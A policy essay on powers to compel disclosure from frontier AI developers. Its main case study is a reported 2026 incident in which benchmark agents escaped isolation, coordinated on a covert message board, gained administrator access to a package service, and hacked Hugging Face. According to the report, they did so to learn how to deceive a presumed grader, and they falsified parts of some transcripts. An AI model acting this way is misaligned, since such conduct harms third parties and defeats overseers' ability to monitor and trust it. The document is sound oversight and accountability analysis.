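# Powers to compel disclosure from frontier AI developers

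## What compelled disclosure is, and why outsiders know so little

Compelled disclosure means handing over information, testimony or access on demand because the law requires it and penalises refusal. The best-known tool is the subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or give testimony. In the United States, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also issue civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas and are issued before any lawsuit. The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, notes that the FTC can also run wide-ranging studies of an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, and can obtain non-public information for them. In the European Union, the European Commission may formally request information from a model provider under Article 91 of the AI Act.

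Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each law defines the group differently. A US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, which the AI Now Institute criticised for excluding every system then in operation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under any of these definitions, the companies hold most of the information needed to judge whether their systems are safe. Outsiders could get that information through an investigating body, meaning a public or independent organisation that has the power to compel disclosure and that the developer does not control.

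### Publication, reporting duties and contracts

Developers already tell outsiders a fair amount, most of it without being compelled. With a major release, a company usually volunteers a system card, a document that describes the system's properties and risks, and the company decides what to include. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that the cards often leave out how a test worked and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators who took part.

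A fixed reporting duty removes a company's choice about whether to report, but lawmakers must decide in advance what the report covers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar provisions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that both statutes call for "summaries". The evaluation data, methods and raw incident logs stay with the company, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check the summaries against them. A fixed duty also misses whatever its drafters left out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models,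 but the breach did not trigger SB 53's reporting rule. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the rule covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

Access by contract can go very deep, which makes it harder to tell apart from compulsion. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. The result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 summarises that report's main conclusion. METR thought it plausible that the developers' own agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing, and that they might have a reason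 to try.

The four companies could have declined to take part, though. Other agreements have had much tighter terms. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four outside assessors. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which OpenAI employees the assessors can speak to. A month earlier Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, described a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential passages but does not seek approval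 over the full text. Government reviews can also depend on developers' consent. In August 2026 Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that the Trump administration would not publish the framework for its voluntary reviews of advanced models.

When disclosure is compelled, an official chooses the question, can ask it after something starts to look odd, and can punish a refusal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between information that EU authorities receive passively through filings and information they can actively obtain. They can demand full access to documentation and datasets, inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, obtain source code.

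Kwon and Casper point out a weakness in this power, which is that officials have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. A federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the US Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But if a company uses a model only internally, nothing would prompt the department to ask about it. New York's law helps a little by requiring developers to register with the state. Officials will then know which companies to ask, though not what those companies are running.

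### What a developer knows

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of source that an auditor might want from a developer, from model weights to casual conversations with staff. A developer knows what data went into a model, where the data came from, how each training run went and how much computing power it took. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists data acquisition, safety practices, testing before release and effects after release among the areas where outsiders lack information. Records of computing use are probably more useful than they look, since a large training run should leave traces in them even when nobody has announced it.

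Developers also test their models internally for dangerous abilities, such as writing working exploit code, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users. The full record includes the prompts, scoring rules and logs. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with any request and so shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. People who see only the published score rarely learn the exact test conditions, and cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

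Outsiders also know little about models that have not been released. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper explain why this internal deployment is a particular problem. The internal version often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions, for instance to write experimental code or launch training runs, and it produces none of the user reports, press coverage and outside research that follow a public product. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list facts that would help outsiders judge the risk, including how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and who may use the models and for what. Companies disclose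 some of this information, but only when they choose to. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos Preview model widely before release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that its provider uses only internally.

Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, now do a good part of this internal work. A run can leave a transcript, the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. If an agent does something it should not, the transcript is likely to be the most detailed account of what led to it, and for internal runs it is stored on the developer's own systems. The final output is a poor substitute for the transcript, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to become even less informative as developers combine several interacting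 models in one system.

The rest of the evidence concerns how people decided that a model was safe enough to use or release. It includes board minutes, release checklists, approval emails and logs of concerns that staff raised with management. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff, because actual practice can differ from written policy.

Dissent within AI companies is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to see. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published an open letter, which Computer Weekly covered in *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share risk information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns. Since then, SB 53 has required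 large developers to publish some of this information and run an anonymous internal channel for concerns. It also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something may well not be covered.

### Why system cards and public models do not close the gap

Anyone with an account can test a public model, and many researchers do. They have black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and see only its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum an auditor needs, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

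White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights or its internal computations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this allows auditors to attack the model more effectively, interpret better what it is doing, and train it further to probe it. They add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and the findings of internal evaluations. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It could include, for example, the probabilities behind each word or a sample of internal logs. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that how useful each level is depends on the task. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only black-box access in practice.

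Even unlimited queries to a public product don't reveal a developer's other systems, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, special versions for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public gets. An auditor can correctly establish that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The company can also change the public product's filters, instructions or rule for choosing which model answers, after which last month's test describes an earlier version of the system.

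More publication would help only up to a point, because some details are dangerous in public. For example, a full description of a safeguard could help people get round it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing high-level summaries and reserving the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. They also think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in such reports, since a written record can be used against a company if its claims later prove false. That seems right for claims that somebody will eventually be able to check. It is less convincing for a model that never leaves the company, because any evidence against the company's claims may stay inside it too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access to the models and the systems around them will struggle to confirm what a report contains.

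### Three tests for any investigating body

A power to compel disclosure could support different kinds of oversight. In a standing audit, an outsider regularly checks a company against set standards, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In supervision, officials oversee the company continuously, may ask for information at any time, and have discretion over how to respond. US nuclear facilities, which Kwon and Casper contrast with AI companies, come close to this, with government inspectors who work on site and see monitoring data in real time. An incident investigation is a one-off inquiry into the causes of a particular event. The powers needed for each will differ, but the same three tests apply: whether the overseeing body can obtain the evidence, whether it can understand it, and whether it can know if the evidence is complete.

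A power to compel disclosure has to reach the right companies, people and material, including transcripts as well as finished reports. Whether it does is largely a question of law. Exceptions will also limit it, such as legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer.

A body that obtains the information it asks for may still fail to understand it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep the necessary expertise at scale. The volume of material is another obstacle. Mother Jones reported that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Investigators also need context to interpret documents. If they don't know who wrote a risk assessment, or what pressure its writers were under, they may give it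 too much weight.

Current arrangements are weakest on completeness. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors typically work for a few weeks, take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect an undisclosed training run or deliberate concealment. Only at the highest level would auditors expect to catch even sophisticated deception, including selective disclosure, and that level appears infeasible today. METR's work with the four companies had a similar limit. METR states that, apart from the redactions identified in its report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it covers only the material METR saw. A legal penalty would give a company a reason to hand over documents it would rather keep, but an investigator who doesn't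 know about a training run will not notice that its records are missing.

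## What an inquiry by consent could establish: the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated a serious incident inside OpenAI with the company's permission but no power to compel it. OpenAI gave them far more than the black-box access most evaluators get, and they described in detail how they got that access. The case shows fairly well what an inquiry by consent can establish when the company is mostly willing to help.

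### How the agents got into Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and its agents did most of what followed. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran both without some of the usual safeguards.

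OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with each other or with the open internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for other ways to pass. They left messages for one another and got online through an internal service that supplied software packages. On the internet, they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its production servers and copy private data, including four code repositories.

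Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July. For about a week, the company that held the transcripts did not know that they recorded a break-in, and a regulator with full powers to demand documents would have had little reason to ask OpenAI for them.

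### The terms of the inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, the evaluation non-profit. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, joined them under contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the seven questions the two sides had agreed on:

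- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated, and how
- whether the benchmark itself contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The others resemble questions in an earlier METR post on investigating such incidents, but the agreement left out several topics from that post. The investigators were not to ask whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

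OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The inquiry's scope did not include checking whether a model had gained that access earlier. The chosen dates also excluded other relevant events. By OpenAI's account, agents were leaving each other messages by 12 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May, and agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July.

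Within these limits, the access was generous. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning text and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

The investigators also could not query the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that the investigators could not test explanations by rerunning the model under changed conditions and had to infer causes from the record.

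METR took no payment, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators estimate that this use was worth roughly $400,000.

### The reading load

Wijk and colleagues say they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They made three two-day visits, on 30–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August, and also attended on the evening of 29 July, according to a footnote and a timeline in the appendix. If all three people attended throughout, they had 18 person-days. That works out at about 72 transcripts and nearly 3,900 messages or files per person per day.

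The average understates the problem, because OpenAI provided 1,196 of the transcripts only for the last visit. Some duplicated earlier material, but about 1,000 were new, or roughly 170 per person on each of the final two days.

Nobody could read the transcripts at that rate, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about fifty hours to read a million tokens, more than anyone had in one visit.

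The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI helped by raising their rate limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than three people could check closely. Wijk and colleagues write that they had to defer substantially to the agents. The investigators ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans or evading security checks. For three of these searches, they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the final visit.

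More investigators and more time would have helped. A power to compel disclosure would not by itself have solved this problem and might have made it worse, since a company under a legal order can hand over everything it has, leaving investigators with more to review.

### How the evidence grew

When the investigators arrived, they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, along with a partial reconstruction of the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full message record, though the record arrived late on the last day of the visit. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

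On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also said they were happy to go ahead with what they had, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the complete record would take substantially more time.

The gaps were large. On the second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and tried to find the agents that had written them. They succeeded for three. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six, and its larger test suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and provided the 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search similar to the one they had proposed. This time they sampled 100 messages and traced nearly all of them to an agent in the set. They estimate that they ended up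 with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

To its credit, OpenAI checked the investigators' estimate, confirmed that its first selection was badly incomplete, and collected the rest, but it was free not to. If it had ended the inquiry after the second visit, the investigators could have published only a report based on a minority of the activity. They would have disclosed that the rest was missing, but readers would have had no way of knowing what it involved.

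### What the investigators added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI gives no total for the agents involved, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues also describe the division of labour, which OpenAI only sketches. They report that a few agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest.

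The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out, within hours of finding each other, how to produce the flags. In their reasoning text, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route, so they looked for information about the scorer in order to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI mentions attempts to trick the evaluator, but not as the main reason for the attack.

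The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were stealing answers, part of the remedy is to store the answers more securely. If they were attacking a third party to learn how to deceive a grader, the more worrying problem is how the models respond to oversight, which better storage will not fix. The investigators' reading, which they could support with the reasoning text, seems the more convincing of the two.

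They also used the reasoning text to ask whether the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong, which would be hard to learn from a security log. The agents often noted that the attack lay outside their task, and some raised ethical objections, but this rarely changed what they did. An AI classifier searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and the search found between three and six genuine cases. None of those agents tried to do so. The classifier may have missed some cases, so the true number may be higher.

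The reports appear to conflict on one point of fact. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs. Both were published on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so nobody reconciled the two statements before publication.

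Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report also omitted the specific prompt given to the agents. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only the intended vulnerability and were told that any other approach would fail.

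### What stayed open

The largest gap concerns OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI discloses that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board. It also discloses that the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

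These are useful admissions, but they come from OpenAI alone. The public does not know who advised that the run could continue, what the leaders had heard by 7 July, or whether anyone objected to the restart. The alerts fell within the period the inquiry covered, but the agreed questions were all about the models and the benchmark, not the staff.

The investigators also could not check OpenAI's account of the causes in training. OpenAI reports that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. It also reports preliminary experiments in which the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for its public products. That result is reassuring about those products if it is right, but the investigators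 could not check it either. OpenAI also removed from their report some context about how the research model was trained and used.

The investigators also saw very little from before 7 July. They read one transcript, which they had asked for, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. They understood from OpenAI that moving to a fresh copy of the package service on 6 July had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old deployment's storage. Some of the earlier record may therefore still exist, and a body with the power to compel disclosure could ask for it.

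A smaller open question is why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was, and OpenAI's published timeline has no entry that explains it. Somebody at the company could presumably find out what happened.

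The reliance on AI agents casts doubt on the findings more generally. Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no specific case but were not confident that they would have. The broad findings, such as the existence and scale of the message board, are probably not much affected by these problems, because there is so much direct evidence for them. The estimates of how often agents reasoned in a particular way are weaker.

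### How independent was it?

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published text. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these to be published, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

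An inquiry on these terms was arguably not really independent. The company under investigation set the dates, excluded its own conduct, supplied the evidence and the tools for reading it, and controlled what the public would see. Mother Jones made a similar complaint about the outside assessments that OpenAI announced later.

The investigators themselves provide some of the best evidence for this criticism. They acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. This disclosure was honest, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if METR had not needed developers to invite it again.

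However, the investigators stand by their substantive claims. They state at the start of the report that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This statement has some value because, where OpenAI removed a passage, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers so, and the investigators could use the statement to warn of any important removal on which they had failed to agree. They also published findings unfavourable to OpenAI, including the scale of the attack and an account of the motive that differs from the company's. And OpenAI twice extended an inquiry that it could have let end after two days.

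The statement, like METR's similar assurance about its work with four developers, covers only removals from the text. The agreed scope probably limited the report more than the redactions did. A legal power would most directly change that scope, because an investigating body could then choose its own questions and dates. The body would also have less reason to worry about being invited back, but it would still need engineers to explain the data, and they can be slow to do so if they resent the inquiry.

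### When the company says no

OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate in July. The breach was public, another company had suffered it, and a credible outside report could help restore trust. Developers don't always have such reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model for testing to "a top British AI safety institute". This is presumably the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, which depends on developers to submit them voluntarily. Semafor gave no reason for Anthropic's decision, and there may have been a good one. It reported fears in the UK that Washington alone would review frontier AI.

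Anthropic did agree to some outside scrutiny. Semafor reported in the same brief that the company had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, a description that fits METR. But when scrutiny depends on consent, the developer picks its examiner. METR may well be an excellent choice, but the British government would still not have its own test of a model that people in Britain may use.

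Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company for longer periods. This could help with several of the problems the Hugging Face investigators met. An embedded evaluator would have time to learn how the company stores its data, and might hear about an alert like the one of 27 June soon enough to act on it.

The pledges' value depends on terms that a company can set for itself: which systems the evaluators may see, whom they may question, what they may publish, and whether the company can send them away. The terms that Mother Jones reported for OpenAI's outside assessors are not encouraging on access to systems or staff. If similar terms applied to embedded evaluators, an evaluator could spend a year in OpenAI's offices without getting to interview the staff who had handled an alert.

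## Compulsory powers governments already hold over AI developers

The Hugging Face investigators kept to the dates and questions OpenAI accepted, because they had no legal power to insist on others. Governments do have such powers, and since August 2026 they have begun to use them on OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union's powers go furthest, because its AI Act gives officials the right to obtain information about AI models and to test them. American officials have also sent formal demands about the summer's incidents, but under consumer protection and other general laws.

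### From a request to a recall in the EU

Until August the EU also depended on developers' consent for access to their models. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesperson avoided saying whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos.

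On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce, through its AI Office, the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's news service, notes that the rules had already applied to new models for a year. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

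The mildest formal step is a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the rules already require, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The request must:

- state its legal basis and purpose
- specify what information the Commission wants
- set a deadline
- warn of the fines for an answer that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

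The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

The words "any additional information" could give the Commission broad access to a developer's records, presumably including transcripts, alert logs and the minutes of a meeting at which staff decided to restart a test. The Commission would have to connect these records to a duty under the Act, but that should not be hard after a serious incident, since several of those duties are about safety.

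The Act allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a company before sending it a request. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool, with the formal powers to follow if talks do not resolve its concerns. Refusing a dialogue is not among the Act's grounds for a fine, so a company takes part by consent.

A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work from a provider, but it cannot send the request itself. The Commission may agree if the panel gives good reasons and the access is necessary and proportionate, but it is free to refuse. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* suggests that a well-supported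 complaint could lead to a request for information.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may also evaluate a model without first requesting information, to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The main reason the Act gives as an example is a qualified alert, which is an official warning from the scientific panel.

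Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface software uses to send a model inputs and receive its outputs, and through other technical means "including source code". This wording leaves unclear how much of a model's internals officials may access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, settles most of the doubt. Access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators may receive any access the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it.

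The regulation also addresses some ways a company could comply without being much help. The Commission can set minimum technical standards for the connection, so a provider cannot offer one too slow for serious testing. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A company that could watch the tests would learn which behaviour the evaluators were looking for, and could prepare its explanations or adjust the model before they finished.

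On paper, this is far more than the Hugging Face investigators had. Evaluators with the weights could rerun the research model the investigators could not query. But they would first have to establish that the Act covers a model OpenAI never meant to release, and get the company to restore it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous twelve months.

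METR would be an awkward choice under these criteria because it has agreements with several developers and accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face inquiry. The regulation does not automatically disqualify such experts, which is probably wise, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned by working with the companies. A provider may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

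Once officials have found a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the provider must appear at first sight to have broken the rules.

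Article 93 also lets the Commission settle. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases in which companies change their behaviour and the Commission makes no finding that they broke the law. A settlement may be the quickest way to get better safeguards, but it is less useful for finding out what happened, since a company could promise to fix its monitoring before anyone has established who dismissed an alert.

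### Interviews and inspections

These articles cover documents, information and access to the model, but none lets the Commission summon an engineer for questioning. The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers answer on its behalf. The implementing regulation adds no power to interview anyone. It refers to employees' access to the model, but gives evaluators no right to speak to those employees.

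*The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, noted this weakness before the powers took effect. Orrick said the Act did not generally empower the Commission to conduct interviews, take statements or carry out inspections, whereas the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets did.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which the EU adopted in July 2026, has since narrowed the gap for certain AI systems, meaning products built on models, that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 75a of the amended Act, inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, and ask staff for oral or written explanations, which they may record. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

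These powers do not extend to models as such. According to the Commission's summary of Article 75, the AI Office directly supervises mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT would presumably qualify, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. It would be much harder to argue that a research model in an internal test qualifies. The premises must also be in the EU, so inspectors could not enter OpenAI's San Francisco offices and question the responders who advised on 27 June that the run could continue.

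Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which would be useful after an incident. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent power for models. They let the Commission request transcripts, but don't expressly let it order a company to stop deleting them in the first days after an incident. In the Hugging Face case, it is still unclear whether the agents' earliest messages survive.

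### What non-compliance can cost

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently ignored a request for information, gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, withheld access to a model, failed to carry out a measure under Article 93, or breached the underlying rules.

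Christoph, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access. Article 101 contains no such cap. The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which Mondaq cites for false or incomplete information about AI systems. Under the lower cap, a company with evidence of a serious breach could face a smaller maximum fine for hiding the evidence than for the breach. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for hiding it would be no smaller. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent.

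Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, even an invitation to a dialogue, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

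### The Commission's requests since August

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before it had any power to demand the information. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that an official said on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission before the news became public. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

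The EU sent its first formal requests in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right for those Borak had already reported. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered training data summaries and copyright, and went to companies that had not published such summaries or taken part in informal talks.

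According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 companies applies only to the copyright questions. If that is right, far fewer may have had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they include some of the most advanced developers.

Questions about the incidents themselves came later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November that the AI Office had sent the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the approach to October.

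According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go beyond the ones OpenAI agreed to in July, which did not cover the wider pattern of incidents or the company's own safeguards.

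Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission needed to ask because, although the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, it had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI was in that position for about a week after the Hugging Face attack, so its honest answer to a request for information sent on 17 July could have been completely wrong.

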